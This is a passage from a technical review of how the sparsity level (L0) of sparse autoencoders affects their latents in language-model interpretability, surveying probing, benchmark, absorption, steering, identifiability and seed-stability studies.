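Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that probes perform better on average when the SAE has a higher L0, while its width makes little difference. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, and trained probes for each SAE on all 113 tasks, with 1,024 training examples where available. They don't describe a peak in performance, perhaps because Gemma Scope doesn't include SAEs with a high enough L0.

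They then took the SAEs with the largest L0 at three widths and tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods that work directly on the model's activations improved results. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data. An SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. So a higher L0 improved the probes but didn't make them better than simpler methods. Too low an L0 can't fully explain why SAE probes do worse than these methods, unless even the largest L0 in Gemma Scope was too low.

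Karvonen and colleagues compared a wider range of measures for SAEBench. They trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2b and the smaller Pythia-160M, with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. Their main results are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b.

| Measure | What it tests | Effect of a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations | Better |
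| Absorption | Whether general latents fail to fire because specific ones have taken over | Better |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its language as French | Better, with the best scores above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class | Better, with the best scores above 400 |
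| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can detect a labelled concept | Often best at moderate values |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off gender latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Often best at moderate values |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent fires | Often worse |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a higher range, 200 to 250, for the same layer. The two recommendations are for different purposes, and a compromise between tasks doesn't have to be the L0 at which latents match features.

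The results for RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation are the more serious conflict. Both test whether latents keep concepts apart, so scores should fall if an L0 above 250 makes latents mix features, but they were best at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues didn't expect this, and suggested that a low L0 forces several concepts into fewer active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later gave a similar explanation for merging.

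However, both measures also reward accurate reconstruction, which might explain why they favour such a high L0. In RAVEL, the edited reconstruction replaces the model's activation, so anything the SAE failed to reconstruct is lost. In targeted probe perturbation, Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after switching latents off. If an SAE with a low L0 leaves part of a concept in the error, switching latents off doesn't remove that part, and the SAE gets a worse score. A high L0 could therefore improve both scores even if the latents became no cleaner.

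The automated interpretability measure has the opposite bias. One language model writes a description of a latent, and a judge uses it to predict which of 14 short texts activate the latent. Ten of these are random texts of 128 tokens. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 20, an average latent fires on about 0.03% of tokens. If its firings are independent, it fires at least once in about 4% of random texts. At an L0 of 640, the figure is about 70%. The judge then has to recognise many weak and ordinary activations, which makes the test harder even if the latent's direction stays the same.

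A good score also doesn't rule out merging, because latents at low L0 can be easy to describe and still have the wrong directions. The latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" would probably get a sensible description, since the texts that activate it most strongly would still be French poetry.

### Absorption rates

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the absorption score with a simple example. If the main latent for "starts with S" misses three of ten S-words and other latents fully make up for it, the score is 30%. Full absorption uses one fewer active latent, so we expect less of it when L0 is higher.

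The measurements mostly confirm this. Stępień and colleagues found that, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the score of BatchTopK SAEs fell by about 80% as L0 rose from 20 to 160. Between 160 and 320, the score rose slightly for BatchTopK SAEs and sharply for Matryoshka SAEs, but kept falling for SoftSAE. A minimum between 160 and 320 would fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate, but only two of the three types show one, and the results include no L0 values in between.

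The type of SAE matters as much as L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on the same layer. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. On average, the Matryoshka SAE used one latent for each first letter and the BatchTopK SAE used three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%. So someone who wants a low L0 for readability can avoid most absorption with a Matryoshka SAE, although its inner groups may still merge features because they are narrow.

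Rates from different studies are hard to compare. At an L0 of 40, Stępień and colleagues measured a BatchTopK score little more than half as high as the one Bussmann and colleagues found. The SAEs may have had different widths, and the studies may have used different versions of the score.

The studies also overlap. Bussmann and colleagues took their BatchTopK SAEs from SAEBench, and Chanin worked on SAEBench's absorption measure. Neel Nanda is an author of the papers on SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs and sparse probing. The studies' results support the claim that a very low L0 is harmful, but they aren't independent tests of it. None of the three studies uses $c_{\text{dec}}$, so they don't test whether its bend marks the right L0.

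### The L0 of public SAEs

Most researchers don't train their own SAEs, so the developers of public collections choose L0 for them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their descriptions. They included every SAE that also appears in the software library SAELens with a known L0. They found that most had an L0 below 100 and concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

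Studies and releases since late 2025 still use similar values:

- *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the "canonical" SAEs from Gemma Scope, which have an average L0 close to 100. It refers to Gemma Scope's own page for the view that these are reasonably useful.
- Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses SAEs from this collection with an L0 of only 10 to 20. It aims to test the tools that practitioners actually use, and its main result held when the authors varied L0 on the largest model.
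- Qwen-Scope, a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, followed in May 2026. The SAE from it that *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites has an L0 of 100.
- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe another collection for Qwen3 models, with L0 values of 80 and 160.

He and colleagues don't explain why they chose 80 and 160. On Qwen3-1.7B, they found that L0 had only a small effect on the variance explained, but the model generally predicted text better from reconstructions with the higher L0. Karvonen and colleagues give one reason for the usual range, saying that earlier work found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200. A low L0 also gives a person fewer active latents to read on each token.

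Researchers may keep using an older SAE, and therefore its L0, because its latents already have descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues used the largest available L0 for most of their experiments. To test how well probes work on unfamiliar data, they switched to an SAE with an L0 of 114 because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents.

The estimate of 200 to 250 applies to SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2b. The survey covers SAEs of different widths, trained on different models and layers, so it doesn't show that every SAE with an L0 below 100 has the wrong L0. The best L0 is probably lower for a narrower SAE, and it might also be lower for a layer that represents fewer features at once.

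The harm from an L0 of 100, a little under half the recommended value, is hard to judge even for the layer studied. In the synthetic data with 50 features, a similar shortfall (an L0 of 5 instead of 11) damaged every latent. In Gemma, the probing scores differ by only a few points across the whole sweep, so if the damage is comparable, sparse probing barely detects it.

### Steering with merged latents

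A low L0 might matter more when researchers use latents to change a model's behaviour. To steer a model, they add a multiple of a latent's decoder column to its activations while it generates text. If the column contains parts of several features, steering adds all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this can create combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. The column may also contain negative amounts of features, and the negative of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model.

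Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a column has a cosine of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. Its cosine with the intended feature can still be 0.87, so it looks nearly correct. If features normally have a strength of 1 and a researcher steers with the latent by adding 10 times its column, the model receives 8.7 of the intended feature and 0.5 of each unrelated one. The unrelated parts are negligible when the SAE reconstructs an activation, but here each is half the normal strength of a feature.

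Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why simple baselines did better than SAEs at steering in *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), but they ran no steering experiments to test this.

He and colleagues used a refusal latent from a low-L0 SAE, with an L0 of 80, to steer Qwen3-4B towards refusing requests whether or not they were harmful. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the refusal rate rose from 69% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. Steering with a random latent lowered the refusal rate for unsafe prompts to 2%, which they attribute to general disruption of the model. Steering at an L0 of 80 can therefore work at least partly, although they counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also didn't compare different L0 values for this model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a higher L0 would have worked better.

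The RAVEL results come closest to such a test, because RAVEL measures whether editing one attribute leaves others alone, and scores improve as L0 rises. The results support the conjecture only weakly, since better reconstruction could also explain them. A direct test would be to steer with latents for the same concept from SAEs that differ only in L0, adjust the strength until each has the same intended effect, and compare the side effects.

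## Whether a language model has one correct L0

In the synthetic experiments, L0 has a correct value because the researchers decided which features exist and how often they fire. Applying the same idea to a language model requires four assumptions:

1. An activation vector is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction.
2. The number of features active on an input is a definite quantity.
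3. One average of that number suits the whole SAE.
4. An SAE trained at that average learns the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their study is limited to linear features. They discuss parts of the other assumptions but don't state them as conditions. Any one of the assumptions could fail even if the rest hold.

### Features that are not single directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as circles, which Engels and colleagues showed in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of latents in a GPT-2 SAE that reconstructs the weekday names as a cycle.

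A circle doesn't contain a definite number of linear features. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle in a plane. An SAE with seven latents, one pointing at each day, needs one active latent per day. An SAE with three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can also reconstruct every day exactly, but it usually needs two active latents. Rotating all three by the same angle gives another dictionary that reconstructs every day exactly. The L0 for days of the week is therefore 1 or about 2, depending on how many latents the SAE devotes to them.

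A few circular features would make the true L0 only slightly imprecise. If 10 of 200 active features were circular and each of those took one or two latents, the total would be between 200 and 210. The assumption would be doubtful if curved shapes made up much of an activation vector, but none of the studies of L0 has measured their share. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat activations in general as lying on curved surfaces, which an SAE approximates with flat patches. On that view, the number of latents needed depends partly on how close the approximation has to be.

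Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs fail even when all features are linear, so non-linear features aren't needed to explain the failures. This supports their claim that a wrong L0 does damage, but it doesn't show that a model with non-linear features has a correct L0.

### What counts as one feature

Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate the problem of counting. A blue square activates two latents if there is one latent for each colour and one for each shape, but only one if there is a latent for each of the nine combinations.

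The activations still give some evidence about which count is right. If each combination is the sum of a color direction and a shape direction, the difference between a blue square and a blue circle equals the difference between a red square and a red circle. The nine combinations then span only five dimensions, whereas nine unrelated features would normally span nine. This regularity would be unlikely if the model had a separate feature for each combination, so it is evidence for six features, although later layers could still treat some combinations as units.

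Leask and colleagues looked for such regularities with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and represented each column of a 49,152-latent GPT-2 SAE with about four meta-latents on average. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and other themes. The GPT-2 SAE has an L0 of 42.4. If we count meta-latents instead, about 170 are active on an average token, or fewer if the active latents share some.

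The decomposition is only partial, since the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the columns. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The result is also compatible with a correct L0. All eight GPT-2 SAEs in the study had an L0 between 35 and 44, and a sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to use single latents for combinations of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could therefore argue that Einstein got a single latent because L0 was too low. Training meta-SAEs on dictionaries that differ only in L0 would test this, but Leask and colleagues varied the width instead.

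Rare features cause a different problem, because the total depends on how many of them we count. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the $r$-th most frequent feature fires with probability $10/(r+10)$. The tenth feature then fires on half of all tokens and the thousandth on about 1%.

| Features counted | Average number active |
|---|---|
| 32,768 | 80 |
| 1 million | 115 |
| 1 billion | 184 |

The total keeps growing because the probabilities fall so slowly. If we square each probability, the total levels off at about 9.5, and the first 1,000 features account for almost all of it. A model could therefore have infinitely many features and still have a definite L0, but only if their probabilities fall fast enough.

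Weak features raise the same question. If the features on a token have strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, halving each time, four are stronger than 0.1 and seven are stronger than 0.01. L0 counts features regardless of strength, so someone has to choose the minimum strength that counts. The choice hardly matters for the 50-feature data, because nearly all strengths there are close to 1.

Some directions are active on almost every token. A latent that represents such a direction adds nearly 1 to L0, but if the direction's strength never varies, the decoder bias can represent it without adding anything. Measured L0 can also count one direction many times, as in the SAEs of Delisle and Tan, which spread a single dominant direction over dozens of latents.

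### One average for the whole SAE

Even if the number of active features is definite, an SAE with fewer latents than there are features can't represent them all, so its right L0 is lower. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the right L0 fell from 11 to 7.6. An SAE that narrow should learn the 25 most common features, which account for 69% of all firings, because missing a common feature adds more reconstruction error than missing a rare one.

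We can use the stated firing probabilities to estimate the right L0 at other widths:

| Latents | Estimated right L0 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 11 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only 25 and 50, and the other two values are estimates that don't come from their paper. They expect narrower SAEs to need a lower L0 in general. Nobody can produce such a table for a language model, because it requires a list of the features and how often each one fires. One can still claim that there is a correct L0 for each width.

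But the best L0 may not keep rising with width. Leask and colleagues developed stitching, a procedure that moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one. They first added latents that had no close match in the narrow SAE, which raised L0. They then replaced the narrow SAE's remaining latents with their counterparts from the wide one. This lowered L0 on average, because the more specific latents represented similar information with fewer firings. Both steps reduced reconstruction error on average.

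These two effects may explain why L0 changed so little in their GPT-2 SAEs. With the same sparsity penalty throughout, L0 rose from 35.2 at 768 latents to 43.8 at 6,144, and was still 43.9 at 98,304. A wider SAE's L0 therefore can't be predicted just by counting the features it adds. These values don't show where the best L0 lies, because they resulted from the penalty and weren't chosen for the quality of the latents.

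The average also depends on the text. Suppose a model has 100 active features on a token of simple prose and 300 on a token of code. The true L0 is then 200 on a corpus with equal amounts of each and 140 on one that is 80% prose, even though the model's features are the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allow for this by referring to the correct L0 for a given training distribution. BatchTopK SAEs can use more latents on code than on prose, so variation between inputs is a smaller problem for them than for TopK SAEs.

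Variation between latents is harder to handle, because the right average L0 doesn't guarantee that each latent fires at the right times. A BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all latents, and the projection histograms for Gemma suggested that it can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold, but two JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0 can still divide the firings differently. In one, every latent might fire when it should, while in the other, half fire too often and half too rarely.

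### When a sparse code is unique

Even when the first three assumptions hold and we know the correct L0, training can still return the wrong features if several dictionaries, or several codes for the same dictionary, fit the activations equally well. Researchers call this the problem of identifiability. In its simplest form, we have the correct dictionary and need to know whether only one code rebuilds an activation vector from a few of the dictionary's columns.

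*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition for sparse codes to be unique, based on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, two different codes with at most $m$ active latents each cannot produce the same vector. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2m$ columns that adds up to zero, so those columns would be linearly dependent.

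Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, but the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, written $\mu$, gives a lower limit for it. A theorem that Donoho and Elad published in 2003 uses this to guarantee that a code is unique if its number of active latents satisfies

$$m < \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

For orthogonal columns, $\mu$ is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the number of active latents, so this problem can't arise in the synthetic data with orthogonal features. A dictionary with the columns $f_1$, $f_2$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has a $\mu$ of about 0.71, so the theorem covers codes with one active latent but not codes with two. For example, we can build $f_1 + f_2$ from the first two columns or from the third alone.

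We can apply the condition to the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on Gemma-2-2b, with $h = 32{,}768$ columns in $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions. This calculation is not in *Sparse but Wrong*. So many directions can't all be nearly orthogonal in so few dimensions, and a result called the Welch bound limits how small $\mu$ can be:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{h-n}{n(h-1)}} \approx 0.020$$

Even the best possible dictionary of this size therefore has a guarantee for at most 25 active latents, far below the L0 of about 200 that seemed best for Gemma. Less ideal dictionaries do worse:

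| Dictionary | Largest cosine $\mu$ | Active latents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible for Gemma's dimensions | 0.020 | 25 |
| Random directions in Gemma's dimensions | about 0.12 | 4 |
| TopK SAE trained on Pythia 70M | 0.99 | 1 |

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod measured the cosine in the last row on an SAE with an L0 of 32 (*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

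However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that a sparse code is unique "only when" it is below the threshold, but codes above it can be unique too. Because the theorem covers every possible set of active latents, a single pair of similar columns lowers the limit for the whole dictionary, even if the two corresponding latents never fire together. The theorem also covers negative activations. Most SAEs don't allow them, which removes some of the alternative codes. The calculation therefore shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness at an L0 of 200, but codes there may still be unique.

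The theorem also takes the dictionary as known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. Some results for learned dictionaries allow more active components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Wu and Yu (2018) in which the correct dictionary can be a local minimum of an L1 objective when the number of active components is on the order of $1/\mu^2$. For the best possible dictionary in Gemma's dimensions, $1/\mu^2$ is about 2,500, but for random directions only about 65. Whether the result covers 200 active components depends on how similar the model's features are, on the constant in front of $1/\mu^2$, and on whether the theorem's other conditions hold. Even if the correct dictionary is a local minimum, training from a random start may not reach it.

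*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the theory of identifiability assumes a particular process that generates the data. The theorems give conditions under which a method recovers the true components of that process. They don't establish whether a language model's activations come from such a process, so they can support the fourth assumption only if the first two are already true.

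### Training at a known sparsity

Synthetic data can separate these assumptions. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data as linear combinations of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with exactly 40 active on every input. They then trained SAEs with the correct width and L0 ($k = 40$) from different random starting points, or seeds, and compared the trained SAEs.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
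|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| TopK with negative activations allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlap among active columns | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched columns from two seeds. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in at least one.

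The comparison is unfair to TopK, because the features in these data can have negative strengths and TopK latents can't. But the second and third designs don't have that restriction, and their active latents still differed a lot between seeds. The main fault was in the ordinary SAE encoder, which scores every latent once and couldn't find the codes that its dictionary allowed. When Nelson and colleagues kept the second design's dictionaries but computed the codes with a slower step-by-step search, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

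The Donoho–Elad condition is conservative. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, it covers at most 15 active latents, but the SAEs in the last row, with 40 active latents, agreed almost perfectly and had almost no error.

Nelson and colleagues prove a less demanding guarantee, which depends only on combinations of latents that actually occur. For any two inputs, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. The theorem also requires low reconstruction error and, for every latent, some pairs of inputs that share that latent and no other. Under these conditions, two training runs must end with nearly the same dictionary and codes. Strict hierarchies violate the last condition because any two inputs with "golden retriever" also share "dog", so the guarantee doesn't cover a correct dictionary that has a latent for each.

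The improvement didn't carry over to a language model. On Pythia-160M, again with $k = 40$, the SAE with the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four, but its dictionaries agreed less between seeds than those of plain TopK (0.797 compared with 0.813). Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of training this SAE. Another possible reason is that Pythia's activations are not sums of 40 features. They didn't vary $k$ on this model, so we can't tell from this result whether the cause was a wrong L0 or poor training.

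Similar feature directions make the problem worse. Chaudhry and colleagues generated data from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time, and varied how similar the directions were. When the directions were unrelated, every type of SAE they tried worked reasonably well. When the expected cosine between any two directions was 0.9, a TopK SAE at the correct L0 of 16 had 97.7% dead latents and explained only 47% of the variance. Doubling L0 to 32 still left 96.5% of latents dead. Their own design, which replaces the hard limit with two penalties on the activations, had 41% dead latents at both settings.

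Knowing the true L0 clearly doesn't lead to the true features here, but this case is extreme. A cosine of 0.9 between all pairs of features is far higher than anyone expects in a language model, where most concepts have little to do with one another. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained every SAE without the usual methods for reviving dead latents, and omitting them particularly hurts TopK. A real model might have small groups of very similar features, and training could fail within those groups while working elsewhere.

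### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs that differ only in their seed often learn different latents. If training at the right L0 returned the model's features, the two would be expected to learn the same ones. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

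Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a latent can look like a real concept and still depend on the seed. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

The share of latents that matched between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the width or $k$, and rose with longer training. The effect of $k$ is consistent with the idea that many different dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well when L0 is too high. But it doesn't show that a lower L0 gives better latents. Below the true L0, correlations between features create the pressure to merge them. These correlations are the same for every seed, so SAEs trained with different seeds might learn the same wrong latents. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence against the arbitrary errors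 that a high L0 allows, but it can't rule out merging.

SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity, so some of the disagreement must come from the training method rather than from the model's features or the choice of L0.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports less instability across 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most latents recurred in either nearly every SAE or almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% figure, because these SAEs are much narrower, the model is smaller, and a match requires only similar decoder columns.

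The unstable latents also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in firing rates. The reconstruction and the model's predictions still worsened much less than when they switched off the stable ones.

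The unstable latents from different seeds spanned largely the same space, even though the individual latents didn't recur. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different directions within the same region, just as the three latents for the weekday circle could point in many directions within one plane. They reproduced this in synthetic data whose true features were confined to a few dimensions, where the SAEs recovered the space but not the individual features. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than it may sound, because the unstable latents occupied about 60% of the available dimensions by their measure, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

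These results suggest that the fourth assumption is true for only some latents. An SAE could reliably recover common, influential features at a given L0 while representing the rest arbitrarily. But neither study had a list of GPT-2's or Llama's features, and a latent that recurs in every SAE could still merge features.

### Three positions on the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a correct L0 exists and that anyone training an SAE should look for it. If they are right, measures of latent quality should peak at roughly the same L0, at least for a fixed model, layer, width and text. Combination latents should become rarer as L0 rises towards that value, and agreement between seeds should fall once L0 exceeds it. The Gemma and Llama sweeps, in which sparse probing peaked close to the bend in decoder overlap, fit the first prediction. The SAEBench measures that kept improving above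 an L0 of 400 don't fit it, unless better reconstruction explains the improvement.

Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of latents that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. If they are right, widening an SAE will keep producing latents the narrower one lacked, along with new combinations of old ones, and no width will give a final list. Their experiments support this over the range they tested. For example, when they widened a GPT-2 SAE from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the wider SAE's latents had no close match in the narrower one. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task, but leave open whether canonical units exist and could be found by another method.

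This position is compatible with each width having a correct L0. An L0 can be too low for a particular SAE, and merge its latents, even if the best dictionary of that width is only one of several useful descriptions of the model. The two positions conflict only if the correct L0 is supposed to be a property of the model itself. The narrow-SAE experiment is evidence against that stronger claim, because the correct L0 changed while the data stayed the same.

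A third view is that L0 is a choice that depends on purpose. Chaudhry and colleagues write that sparsity is an unknown property of the data in classical signal recovery, but typically a design choice in interpretability. In their tests on synthetic data, the adaptive LASSO settled near the true number of active features by itself. They count this as a drawback, because a researcher can't use the method to choose a different level of detail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat similar behaviour in JumpReLU SAEs as a strength.

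If the right L0 depends only on what the SAE is used for, the best value should differ between tasks, and no single value should make latents cleaner in general. SAEBench's mixed results fit the first prediction. The synthetic experiments contradict the second, because too low an L0 merged features that a researcher might want to study separately, whatever the purpose. A low L0 can still suit someone who only needs a short description of an activation.

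An experiment could separate the three views by training SAEs at several widths, each with a range of L0 values and several seeds, and scoring them on many tasks. If scores on different tasks peaked at the same L0 at each width, a correct L0 for each width would be the best explanation. If that L0 also stopped changing once the SAEs were wide enough, the model itself might have a true L0. Peaks at different L0 values for different tasks would favour treating L0 as a choice. The scores would have to be corrected for the better reconstruction at high L0.
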